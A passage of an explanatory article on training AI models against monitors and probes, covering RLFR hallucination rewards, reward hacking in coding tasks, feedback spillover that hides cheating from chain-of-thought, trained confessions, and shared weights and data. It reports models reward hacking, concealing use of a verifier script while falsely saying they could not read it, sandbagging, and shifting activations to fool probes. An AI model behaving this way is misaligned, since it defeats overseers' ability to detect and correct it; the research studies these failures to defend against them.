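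A week later, Byrnes added a correction, crediting a discussion with Rhys Gould. The belief side could already contain one plan to deceive in a way that triggers the alarm and another to deceive in a way that does not. Predictive learning would neither create the second plan nor favour it, but if the model happens to carry it out, the policy gradient will make it more common. A plan that only partly avoids the alarm might also earn some extra reward, so training could reach the full plan in small steps. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the language-model version, because the reward cannot directly rewrite what the system believes.

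The correction gives up an important part of the original claim. Under the corrected claim, a closed belief side in the three-answer example may keep the unflagged cheat at probability zero, but it cannot stop the cheat from becoming more likely once its probability is above zero. The protection is therefore weaker the more undetected ways to misbehave the model has already learned from ordinary data, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has probably learned more than a few.

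One commenter suggested that the human version works because the brain's monitor is robust. Byrnes replied that it is not very robust even in people. As his main example, he thinks many autistic adults learned in childhood to avoid eye contact and direct their attention elsewhere because the innate reaction was overwhelming. They still understand that someone is angry, but the understanding no longer triggers the reaction. If he is right, the monitor fails while the beliefs stay intact, and it fails because of what a person chooses to look at and think about, which the separation does not control.

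Another commenter asked why the brain's system counts as "interpretability". Byrnes answered that the argument applies to anything that takes in activations and puts out numbers, including a team of researchers who study the model for a week after each step. The argument therefore depends on which weights the score trains. In a more sceptical reply, a commenter doubted that brains use such a scheme for anything as complicated as caring about other people's minds, though it might work for moving an object.

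The practical obstacle is that language models have no known set of weights that holds desires but not beliefs. One reply proposed using gradient routing to create one, but left open whether this would reduce performance too much and whether training would still undermine the monitor indirectly. Another proposed having the system learn by rewriting its prompt instead of its weights, so that people can read what it learned at the end.

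### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire, an interpretability company, protects what the probe reads more simply, by freezing it. In February 2026, the company presented reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), which *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

The researchers had the model answer fact-heavy questions from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts from Obeso and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, checked the claims with web search, and the researchers trained probes on the resulting labels. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, the model reviews it in a separate exchange and maintains, retracts or corrects it. A third probe grades retractions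 and a fourth grades corrections. The relevant grade is the main part of the reward.

During training, the two grading probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. To keep the text natural, the researchers multiplied the probe's score by scores for legibility and staying on topic, both assigned by the original model. They also kept the ratio of corrections to retractions at 60 to 40, because retractions are easier to learn. Training lasted 360 steps. The researchers report that computing rewards for the first 300 cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had checked every output.

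Hallucinations fell by 58% in total, but the trained model by itself hallucinated only 10% less than the original. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which affected everything that followed. The last 13 points were the net effect of resolving individual hallucinations. The total also depended on generating 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to pick the best.

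With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no RLFR training, the original model achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained model achieved when the corrections weren't inserted into its answers. The 10% figure is the most relevant to the effect of the reward on the model itself.

Several checks suggest that this 10% is a real improvement. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not improve by saying less. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. The trained model's scores on most standard tests barely moved, although MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. However, Gemini produced both the labels for the probes and the final evaluation, using the same prompts and tools. If the model had learned to write falsehoods that Gemini tends to accept, the results would not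 show it. The researchers audited many of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the probes still worked after training. In one training run, they had the grading probes choose among 32 candidates. The rates of successful correction and retraction were essentially the same whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's. When the detection probes ran on the trained model's activations, 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were real hallucinations, but they caught only 56% to 61% of all hallucinations.

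*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own shorter account, concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment does not really support this comparison. The reward came from a frozen copy, so changing the trained model's representations did not by itself raise the reward. Their stability is therefore weak evidence of how easily they would have changed if training had rewarded it. The evidence better supports the paper's narrower claim that honest retraction and correction were easier to learn in this experiment than text that fools the probes. The paper acknowledges that more optimisation might change this.

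Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, since it advertises Silico, its platform for designing models, in its account of the research. RLFR is one method, tested on one kind of behaviour in one model. It is a good demonstration that a monitor-based reward can work without destroying the monitor, but not yet evidence that such rewards usually do.

Other researchers adopted frozen copies for the same reason. *EDIT* (2026) trains a language model to grade exam answers and includes the model's estimate of the mark in the reward. The stated reason for using a frozen copy is that a model scored on its own activations could shift this estimate instead of grading more faithfully. In 200 test answers, the trained model's beliefs about the mark stayed close to the frozen copy's, which suggests that the copy was still a fair stand-in. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which generates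 practice problems, freezes its reader so that the reward depends on the problem and not on the changing hidden states. It also reports that a probe's accuracy and calibration were not enough to predict whether training would succeed. *Drop the Act* (2026) feeds each piece of the current model's reasoning into a frozen copy and scores the copy's activations with a probe.

The drawback of using a frozen copy in these designs is that the probe no longer reads the internal state of the model that wrote the text, so it becomes a kind of text monitor. If the trained model has learned that a claim is false but outputs it anyway, and the frozen copy never learned this, the copy's activations may show no sign of a problem. The original reason for reading activations was to catch cases where a model's output contradicts what it has learned, and a probe on a frozen copy can catch them only to the extent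 that the copy has learned the same facts.

### Whether old probes survive training

In later work at Goodfire, Fel and colleagues tested several tasks and found that the original probe "remains largely reliable when no gradient flows through its score". When they let the gradient through in a reinforcement learning task, the model stopped cheating, but the original probe became much worse at detecting cheating. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect cheating. The direct term therefore appears to make a fixed probe much less reliable, and deleting it helps.

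Results are more mixed in studies where the reward does not include a monitor. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that a probe from before reinforcement learning could still read models whose answers had collapsed into a single verdict. But in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), ordinary training on a coding reward reduced a fixed probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so about half of the fixed probe's drop occurred because it no longer matched the changed model. A firewall would not have prevented the drop, because no monitor was influencing training.

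Training directly against a probe can improve a model's behaviour as well as its probe scores. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) sends gradients through probes for harmful content and dishonesty, with a KL term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Fixed probes soon failed because training moved the model's activations across the probe's boundary while the model remained harmful. Updating the probes after every step made harmful answers much rarer and improved honesty, and new probes could still detect both properties. Fel and colleagues compared this approach with rewards from a frozen copy on the harmfulness task. The frozen copy gave less harmful models at the same level of usefulness and preserved monitoring better. This result favours indirect pressure, but it comes from a company that had already built a method on it.

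### Penalties and screening in a coding task

*Steering RL Training*, a project from the MATS research programme, measured what happens when a model can earn an ordinary task reward by cheating. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a flaw in the grading that let the model define the function meant to test its code, and so pass without solving the problem. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called *reward hacking*. At the start, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of answers. With no intervention, it discovered the flaw within about 80 to 100 training steps and then exploited it in 79% of test answers.

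The researchers tried penalties and screening with several monitors, three runs for each combination. None of the interventions sent a gradient through the probe.

A perfect monitor, which used the real test results, cut cheating to about 0% with a penalty and 0.9% with screening. Screening removed every successful cheat from training, but the model still increasingly tried to redefine the test function in answers that were otherwise correct. Nothing in the screened data discouraged that habit, just as the flagged cheat in the three-answer example got an update of zero.

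With the linear probe as a penalty, none of the three trained models reward hacked, though the probe classified only about 80% of outputs correctly during training. With the probe as a screen, one run in three ended in reward hacking. A language model judge was right only about half the time during training. As a penalty it still gave some protection, because it flagged most of the cheats along with many legitimate answers, but as a screen it failed in two runs out of three. Screening did less damage to coding ability than the penalty did, by about 2.3 percentage points at equal monitor accuracy, because a false alarm removes a training example instead of teaching the model that good code is bad.

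One run failed for a reason that has nothing to do with fooling the monitor. The researchers had made a monitor that was right 90% of the time by flipping labels at random, and used it for penalties. A correct answer earned 3 points plus 0.5 for proper formatting, and the penalty was 3. A cheat therefore earned 0.5 when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when it did not:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A wrong but honest answer earned 0.5, so on problems the model could not solve, cheating earned more on average than failing honestly. With a penalty of 4, cheating would have earned an average of −0.1. The two would have earned the same with a penalty of 3 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.3. A developer could discover that the penalty was too low with simple arithmetic before training, and no firewall would correct this mistake.

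In runs that ended in cheating, monitor accuracy also fell by about 16 points between the start and the end. The researchers saw signs that some models had learned to exploit the monitors' weaknesses, but thought they had too few runs to be sure.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, followed up with ten runs per setting, twice as many training steps and two further tasks, and got more pessimistic results. With simple penalties from a probe or a judge, most runs in the coding task still ended in reward hacking. The models first cheated in ways that the probe already misjudged. Later, their activations shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score, even though no gradient had passed through the probe. Researchers who rewarded models for escaping detection had already shown that rewards alone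 can produce such a shift.

A difference in training data helps explain why the two studies got different results. The successful probe in *Steering RL Training* was trained on examples of cheating on the same kind of problem, while the main probe that Wong and colleagues used was trained on other data. When they trained a probe on examples of the specific cheat, it suppressed the cheating well. However, the activations still shifted in runs that differed from those that supplied the examples. A model can therefore behave well at the end of training even though its monitor has become less reliable.

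Screening with a probe prevented the shift in activations, although some models still cheated in ways the probe missed from the start. Penalties and screening both block the direct term, but they affected the activations differently, so the strength of indirect pressure depends on how much of the reward the monitor controls. Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but were weakly associated with larger shifts.

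### When honesty is the easier solution

Whether a penalty leads to honesty depends largely on what honest work earns. Suppose a correct answer is worth r and the penalty is P. The model solves a fraction s of the problems honestly, the monitor catches a fraction c of cheats, and it wrongly flags a fraction a of honest attempts. Leaving out the formatting points, which both strategies receive, the average rewards are:

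honest attempt: s × r − a × P
cheat: r − c × P

Honesty pays better if

(c − a) × P > (1 − s) × r

The left side is the monitor's ability to tell cheats from honest attempts, multiplied by the size of the penalty. The right side is the reward the model gives up by being honest. With r = P = 3, c = 0.9 and a = 0.1, an honest attempt earns more than a cheat if the model can solve more than 20% of the problems. At 35%, roughly the rate Wong and colleagues observed when cheating began to spread, an honest attempt earns 1.25 and a cheat earns 0.8, including formatting points. At 10%, an honest attempt earns 0.5, less than the 0.8 for a cheat.

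This calculation is weak because c is an average over the cheats the model currently produces. Training makes the caught cheats rarer and the missed ones more common, so c tends to fall. To be safe, the inequality has to hold for the least detectable cheat the model is likely to find. In the three-answer example, the monitor gives the two cheats scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5, but the final result depends only on the 0.1.

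Wong and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They compared real monitors with simulated ones that made errors at random, so that no kind of cheat was more likely to escape detection than another. The simulated monitors worked as well as the real ones or better, with similar or lower accuracy. Accuracy measured before training was a poor guide to how well a monitor would work as a reward. A monitor that is wrong 10% of the time at random is more useful as a reward than one that is always wrong about the same 10% of cases.

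A larger penalty compensates for a small c only up to a point. In the three-answer example, multiplying the monitor's score by more than 4 would make honesty the best option even at a task score of 0.6. But if the unflagged cheat had a monitor score of 0, no multiplier would be enough. Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. In the most heavily penalised setting Wong and colleagues tried, 40% of runs ended up giving only incorrect answers.

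Making honest success more likely avoids these problems. Without a monitor, 100% of runs on hard programming problems ended in reward hacking. Mixing in easier problems reduced this to 60% and delayed the start of cheating by about 70 steps on average. The inequality alone does not predict this, since without a penalty a guaranteed pass always has at least as high an expected reward as an honest attempt. A likely explanation is the size of the update, π(R − mean R). If most honest attempts already succeed, the mean is high, so each appearance of a rare cheat makes it only slightly more likely to recur.

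The same reasoning helps explain why RLFR worked. A model that is unsure of a fact can always retract it, which takes no additional knowledge, and the reward gave no credit for inventing facts. By contrast, in one of Wong and colleagues' tasks, a model wrote short biographies and earned points for both the number of facts and their accuracy. A simple probe penalty did not reduce invention in that task, and their best version of the probe method reduced it by only 9 percentage points. The experiments differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but the difference in results is in the direction the inequality predicts.

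*The Policy Cliff* (2025) explains why the transition can be sudden. If very different strategies earn almost the same reward, a small change in the reward can move the best policy from one to another, with no gradual improvement in between. In the three-answer example, the unflagged cheat is the best strategy if honest work scores 0.89, and honest work is best if it scores 0.91. In both cases, a penalty removes the old form of cheating, so the monitor's score is low.

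*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) shows this ambiguity in practice. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks with a penalty that reached it only through the reward. Three runs that differed only in their random seed all finished with a median monitor score of zero, but the model cheated in 9% of its answers in one run and 93% in another. The researchers could tell the runs apart only by testing the code on cases that the model had not seen.

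## Shared weights reopen the path

A monitor can influence a model through the reward even if the two share no weights. If they do share weights, part of the ordinary gradient also reaches the model, because a stop-gradient blocks the gradient through only one use of a weight, and the weight can still receive gradient through its other uses.

### The gradient is a sum over uses

When a program uses the same weight θ in two places, the gradient of the monitor's loss with respect to θ is the sum of the gradients through each use, as in Demski's formula for partial agency. If the weight is used a hundred times, the sum has a hundred terms, and a stop-gradient around one use removes only one of them.

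For a small example, let x be an input and θx a feature that the model computes from it. The monitor's output is

m = u·sg(θx) + v·θx

The first part reads the model's feature through a stop-gradient. The second part is the monitor's own processing of the input, which uses the same weight. If θ = x = 1, u = 1 and v = 0.5, then m = 1.5. If the correct output is 0 and the loss is m²/2, the slope of the loss with respect to m is also 1.5. Without the stop-gradient, the slope with respect to θ is 1.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 2.25. With the stop-gradient, it is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

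The barrier removes two-thirds of the gradient, but the remaining third does the same damage more slowly. If u and v stay fixed and the step size is 0.1, ten training steps reduce the model's feature from 1 to 0.08 without the barrier and to 0.46 with it. With the barrier, the feature reaches 0.08 after about 33 steps. Both runs approach θ = 0, where the monitor's loss is zero and the model has lost the feature.

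Deleting one term can also reverse the direction of training. If v is −0.5 instead, then m = 0.5, and the slope for θ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 without the barrier but 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 with it. Training with the barrier now raises θ, which increases the monitor's loss. So an engineer who blocks most uses of a shared weight can't assume that the monitor's influence has become small, or even that it has the same direction as before.

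There are two reliable fixes. The code can treat θ as a constant everywhere in the monitor's loss, or the monitor can have its own copy of the weight. The copy works only if nothing later synchronises it with the original.

### Where models and monitors share weights

Embeddings are the shared weights that are easiest to overlook. A language model begins by looking up each token in a table of vectors, called embeddings. Many models use the same table again at the end to score each possible next token. If a monitor that reads text also shares the table to save memory, training the monitor changes how the model represents words. A stop-gradient on the model's later activations doesn't prevent this.

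Another common arrangement is a trunk, a stack of layers that feeds several output heads, like the shared network in the PyTorch forum thread. That thread's solution is enough if the monitor's head reads only activations from the trunk's first run. But some monitors run the trunk a second time, on the model's answer plus a question such as "Is this answer honest?" The second run uses all the trunk's weights again, and a stop-gradient on the first run's activations doesn't block gradients through the second. The adapters that Obeso and colleagues trained with their hallucination probe are a milder case, since both the probe and text generation used the adapters but the original weights didn't change.

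In the extreme case, one model both does the work and judges it, so every weight is shared. A stop-gradient on the answer changes nothing, because the answer reaches the judge as sampled text, and gradients don't pass through sampled text.

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers also uses the same weights to produce two things, the reasoning and the answer. Developers may want to reward or penalise only the answer, so that the reasoning stays untouched as evidence for a monitor. The best experiments on shared weights test whether that works.

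### How a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

OpenAI had found that a model trained against a monitor of its chain of thought can keep misbehaving but stop showing it in its reasoning. The company proposed training only against monitors that read the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) tests this proposal and finds that the reasoning can change anyway, an effect the researchers call *feedback spillover*.

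A language model uses the same weights for every token, so its standard policy gradient update is a sum over tokens. Yan and Hewitt (2026) write out this update in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* for a model that produces reasoning c and then an output o. Every token in both parts gets credit or blame according to the same number, the attempt's reward compared with the average for a group of attempts.

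Suppose the reward has two parts, a task reward T and a penalty P, which is negative when the monitor objects. Both depend only on the output. Write G_c for the gradient of log π(c), which makes the reasoning more likely, and G_o for the gradient of log π(o | c), which makes the output more likely once the reasoning is there. The update is the average of (T + P) × (G_c + G_o), which has four terms:

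| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| T × G_c | Reinforces reasoning that leads to correct answers |
| P × G_c | Discourages reasoning that leads to penalised outputs |
| T × G_o | Reinforces correct outputs |
| P × G_o | Discourages penalised outputs, using weights that also write the reasoning |

Spillover can come from either term that contains P. Drori and colleagues call the route through P × G_o *parametric* spillover, because it depends on shared parameters. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalise that habit to everything it writes.

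Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which starts at 0. The model mentions its cheating with probability σ(θ) in its reasoning and, independently, with the same probability in its output, so both probabilities start at 50%. If each mention in the output lowers the reward by 1 point, the slope of the expected reward is −0.25. A gradient step with a learning rate of 4 moves θ to −1, and both probabilities fall to 27%, although the penalty never depended on the reasoning. If the reasoning had its own weight, the probability of a mention there would stay at 50%.

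The route through P × G_c is *conditional* spillover. Later text depends on earlier text, so candid reasoning tends to produce candid outputs, and penalizing those outputs also discourages the reasoning that led to them. Suppose a model is equally likely to reason candidly or evasively, and earns 1 point for solving the task either way. It mentions the cheating in 80% of outputs after candid reasoning and 20% after evasive reasoning, and loses 1 point for each mention. The average rewards are then 0.2 for candid reasoning and 0.8 for evasive reasoning. By the softmax rule from the three-answer example, the updates are −0.15 and +0.15, respectively.

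Nothing in this second example requires shared weights. If a separate model wrote the outputs, candid reasoning would still earn less.

### Two models, and two kinds of credit

Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each mechanism. In *mind and face*, an idea from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, one model (the mind) writes the reasoning and another (the face) writes the output. The P × G_o term then trains only the face. In *reward targeting*, the code deletes P × G_c, so the penalty no longer affects the credit the reasoning receives. In the example with candid and evasive reasoning, both kinds would now earn 1 point and neither would get an update. With both remedies, the reasoning model learns only from the task reward.

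The researchers compared ordinary training, training with a penalty on the output, and training with the penalty plus one or both remedies. They averaged each result over ten runs. They also applied the penalty's test to the reasoning, but only as a measurement that did not affect the reward.

| Task and model | What the penalty targeted in the output | Result of the penalty | Both remedies together |
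|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal puzzle, Qwen3-8B | Mentions of the script that checks the answer | Correct answers continued, but the reasoning mentioned the script less | No spillover, and reward stayed high |
| Factoring a polynomial's derivative, Qwen-14B | Writing out the fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared from the reasoning | Most of it returned at the same reward |
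| Questions with hints, Qwen3-4B | Mentions of the hint | The model still used the hint but mentioned it much less | Mentions stayed common, but reward was close to 0 |

The terminal puzzle gives the clearest evidence. The model had to submit its answer to a Python script, and the researchers had randomised the correct answer, so the model could find it reliably only by reading the script. A high score therefore shows that the model read the script, even if it never wrote about doing so. Both penalties the researchers tried caused spillover. One penalised the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script, and the other used a language model judge to penalise any talk of reading the code.

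The change is visible in an earlier version of the experiment, in which Qwen3-4B had to find the largest island in a grid. Early in training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the script gave the answer as 7, then checked the grid again. Later, it went straight to the grid without mentioning the script. In most attempts, it also wrote in its output that it couldn't read the code, even though it read the code in the same turn. With the judge's penalty, the model succeeded in 82.6% of attempts, compared with 93.8% without it.

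That earlier work also penalized single phrases, so its results could have a simpler explanation. A model that learns to avoid "ground truth" in its outputs may just be less likely to write those words anywhere, and in some runs it wrote "answer" instead. The judge's penalty is better evidence because it applied to a topic rather than a phrase. The researchers say they did not have to search for settings that produced the effect.

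The hint task gives similarly good evidence of hidden behaviour. The correct answer was random, so the model could do well only by using a hint, such as a remark that a professor had named that answer. After training with the penalty, the model still used the hint but seldom mentioned it in its reasoning.

Drori and colleagues concede that the polynomial task, by contrast, is not a case of obfuscation. They clarified this in the conference version and regret that the word "obfuscate" in their title invites the confusion. The task's unwanted behaviour is writing the expanded derivative, and the prompt included examples of another method, based on the product rule, which avoids that step. If the expanded derivative no longer appears in either the reasoning or the output, the behaviour has gone and a monitor has nothing to miss. The task still shows that a penalty on outputs can cause a large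 change in reasoning.

The paper's abstract reports that the remedies achieve a Pareto improvement over regular training, meaning that they improve monitorability or task performance without reducing the other. This holds in two of the three tasks. In the hint task, each remedy alone kept the reasoning informative but reduced the reward, and using both left almost no reward. Because the training reward was the task reward plus the penalty, the model could have either answered incorrectly or answered correctly and incurred the penalty, and the developers were training for neither outcome.

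Mind and face also needs more memory and computation, because the hardware has to hold two sets of weights and the face has to process the reasoning from scratch before continuing from it. An unoptimised implementation made training about 30% slower on the terminal task with the judge's penalty. The researchers put the upper limit at twice the normal computation and suggest using a smaller face to reduce the overhead.

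Separate weights remove only the parametric mechanism. In the earlier experiments, mind and face alone sometimes preserved the penalised word in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs, as expected if conditional spillover was still occurring. Reward targeting alone blocks conditional spillover but not the parametric mechanism. It would change nothing in the single-weight example, because the whole effect came from the output's own term.

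These models were small, and a larger one may distinguish more sharply between its reasoning and its answers, which would weaken parametric spillover. Its reasoning could still influence its answers, so conditional spillover could remain. The models also left things out or contradicted themselves, but they did not develop a secret code, which would be a much more serious problem for a monitor.

### Reasoning that fails to follow the output

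A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can fail even when training doesn't penalise the model for looking unsafe. Yan and Hewitt trained three models with rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour and compared them with control models trained on the right behaviour. One task set a word limit in the prompt but rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, the model judged pairs of responses that people had rated as equally good, and was rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. The last task rewarded code that passed some of its tests but not all.

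The models trained with the wrong rewards exploited them in 87% of answers on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A language model that read only the task and the reasoning flagged 18% of those answers. In the word-limit task, some outputs were three times the limit, although the reasoning was mostly about staying within it.

In the notation above, this reward has no P. The term T × G_o can train the output directly towards the rewarded behaviour, and T × G_c does not push the model to discuss that behaviour if it can produce it without discussion. The two remedies for spillover would therefore do little here. Using separate models might even be worse, since the face could learn the behaviour by itself while the mind continued to reason about the task as written.

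Two recent remedies strengthen the connection between reasoning and output instead of cutting one. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer what the reward favoured from a training run's answers and their rewards. They then added this description to the prompt during training so that the model being trained would discuss it. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models to increase the mutual information between reasoning and output, a measure of how much each reveals about the other. This recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative.

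### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried a design that shares weights on purpose. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a second output, a *confession*, after its main answer. When prompted by a system message, the model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and reports any uncertainties or judgement calls. The confession is a monitor in the sense used here, except that the model being monitored writes it.

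The main answer earns rewards for many things, including correctness, style and safety. The confession earns a reward only for honesty, which a separate reward model assesses. Admitting to a violation increases the confession's reward without reducing the answer's.

According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used different examples to reward the task and the confession. In 25% of cases, the model did the task and then confessed, and training rewarded the confession instead of the task. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reports that the two rewards were given separately but describes the share as unspecified.

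Let a be the answer, k the confession, R(a) the task reward and H(k) the honesty reward. Ignoring how often each kind of training occurs, the update has two terms:

R(a) × ∇log π(a) + H(k) × ∇log π(k | a)

The important omission is H(k) × ∇log π(a), which would reinforce answers that happen to lead to high-scoring confessions. With that term included, a model could gain by choosing answers that are easy to report on, or by avoiding hard tasks where its report might be wrong. Leaving it out blocks the conditional mechanism, as reward targeting does for reasoning, but not the parametric one, because the two remaining terms still train the same weights. Training the model to confess honestly can therefore change its answers, and training it to give high-scoring answers can change its confessions.

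Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) present shared weights as an advantage in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. When the model confesses, it has access to the activations from its own answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. A separate monitor that reads only text would miss these. Barak, Wu and colleagues have not yet measured how much this access helps, and propose comparing confessions about the model's own answers with confessions about another model's.

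### What the confessions revealed

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not of violations. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unreported.

The figures for hallucination allow a better estimate. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases across five tests, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. It therefore missed about 7% of its hallucinations. It also confessed to hallucinations that had not happened in 11% of cases, against 42.2% in which it correctly had nothing to confess, so about a fifth of its sound answers came with a false admission. (The four published shares add up to only 95.3%, so these ratios are approximate.)

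One experiment used a weak judge for both rewards. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, whether or not the number was right. The judge became worse at noticing failed answers as training went on. The confessions still became more accurate, even though they depended on the same judge, and eventually the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

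Barak and colleagues explain this by arguing that training favors whatever a judge is most likely to accept. Suppose a programming model can solve a task honestly 10% of the time and trick the grader 50% of the time, so tricking the grader earns more reward on average. In the confession, a denial might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can instead point to exactly how it cheated, which a judge can easily check. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward. The same condition decided whether penalties led to honest work, and it is often easier to meet for a confession than for the task itself.

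This condition is harder to meet when the misbehaviour is subtle. Suppose a judge would notice complicated tampering only 0.1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time and mark the confession down. A model would then score higher by confessing to a few trivial faults and leaving out the tampering. The researchers are trying to counter this by giving the judge more computation and penalising omissions more heavily.

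Barak and colleagues also compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model much more likely to identify a violation clearly when it had behaved badly, and changed little when it had not. Results became worse on one test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but often did not say that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

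The gains may come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the confessions they analysed, either before or after confession training. More thorough reports would still be useful to a developer, but they would not show that training can keep confessions honest in a model that is trying to hide something.

### The effect on the main answers

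Keeping the rewards apart does not guarantee that the main answers stay the same. OpenAI's announcement mentions a control model given the same training without the confessions, but the results it presents are about the confessions, as is Barak and colleagues' comparison before and after training. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* includes the claim that performance should be unaffected as part of the method's rationale, not as a measured result. In the experiment with the weak judge, the answers drifted towards a trick, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment without confession training, so it is unclear whether learning to confess sped up the drift, slowed it down or made no difference.

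Work at Anthropic suggests that influence through shared weights can be strong and desirable. Wang and colleagues trained models to report honestly on their own behaviour, and average honesty rose from 27% to 52% across five test settings that differed from the training data. In three of these settings, the models had earlier learned to lie about particular facts. The honesty training did not cover those facts, but the models lied about them less afterwards.

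The same researchers had less success separating an honest channel from a dishonest one. They gave models a specially marked block of output and only ever trained them to be honest inside it. In some versions, they also trained the models to lie in ordinary answers to the same questions, and the models then lied about the same information inside the block. In OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge, by contrast, the confessions improved while the answers got worse. This may be because OpenAI's model learned a trick for passing a test, whereas Anthropic's models learned to lie, which is more likely to carry over to a report.

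*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a low-rank adapter that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training changes only the adapter, so it cannot affect the main answers. The paper contrasts this with confessions, where honesty training could in theory reduce performance. The guarantee does not cover the reporter's own output. The reporter still runs on the main model's weights, so any further training of the main model can change what it reports.

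## Shared data carries influence around the barrier

A monitor with its own weights and no part in the reward can still affect a model if developers use it to filter or label the model's training data. The model can also affect the monitor if they train the monitor on examples the model wrote. Even without affecting each other, the two can learn the same mistake from a shared contaminated source. No gradient passes between the model and the monitor in any of these cases, so a stop-gradient cannot prevent them.

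### A filter with a zero gradient

Suppose developers have a large collection of documents whose risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A monitor scores the documents, and the developers keep those that score below a threshold t. The model learns to write documents like the ones it saw, so the average risk of its outputs, θ, is the average risk of the documents that remain:

θ = t/2

The filter runs before training starts. The training code receives a list of documents, and t does not appear in the computation graph. The computed gradient from the monitor to the model is therefore exactly zero, with or without a stop-gradient. But raising t from 0.5 to 0.6 raises θ from 0.25 to 0.30, so the true slope, dθ/dt, is 1/2. Backpropagation cannot compute this slope, so the developers would have to work it out from the data, as here, or train the model twice with different thresholds.

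Most of this influence is welcome, since a filter that did not change the model would be useless. The harm comes from the monitor's errors. Suppose half the documents are in a style that makes the monitor's scores 0.2 too low. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor lets through documents in that style with a true risk of up to 0.7. Documents in that style then make up 58% of the training data instead of 50%, and the average true risk of the data is 0.31 instead of 0.25. The model learns riskier behaviour and shifts towards the style its monitor misjudges. This harmful shaping comes from the same kind of selection as screening flagged outputs during reinforcement learning.

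A filter can influence a model even if nothing it lets through looks bad. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes several forms of "covert influence", in which a model picks up a bias from data that show little or no trace of it. In one form, the training data are pairs of answers selected from an existing preference dataset. The selector writes none of the text, so choosing examples can be enough to pass on a bias.

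### When the monitor also learns from the model

Now suppose the developers recalibrate the monitor after each round of training. If the model's typical output has become riskier, they loosen the threshold so that the monitor doesn't flag too much ordinary work:

t = a + 0.8θ

The constant a sets the monitor's baseline leniency. If a = 0.3 and the first model learns from unfiltered data, θ starts at 0.5. The threshold t becomes 0.70, the next model has θ = 0.35, and the threshold then falls to 0.58. Both values keep falling until they settle at t = 0.5 and θ = 0.25.

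With a = 0.36, the system settles at t = 0.6 and θ = 0.3. The developers added 0.06 to the constant, but the threshold rose by 0.1 because each increase made the model riskier, which raised the threshold further. If the multiplier were 2.2 instead of 0.8, every round would raise the threshold by more than the last until the filter kept everything, even though the computed gradients between monitor and model would be zero in both directions throughout.

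The Dreamer agents, which learn to play games and control simulated robots, have a similar loop. Each agent has a world model that predicts what will happen next and an actor that chooses what to do. In the first two versions (2020 and 2021), the actor practises inside the world model's predictions while the world model's weights stay fixed, so the actor's gradient never changes them. But the actor also acts in the real environment, and the recordings of what happened become the world model's next training data. If the actor never opens a certain door, the world model never learns what is behind it. Similarly, a monitor trained on a model's outputs gets no examples of behaviour the model hasn't yet shown.

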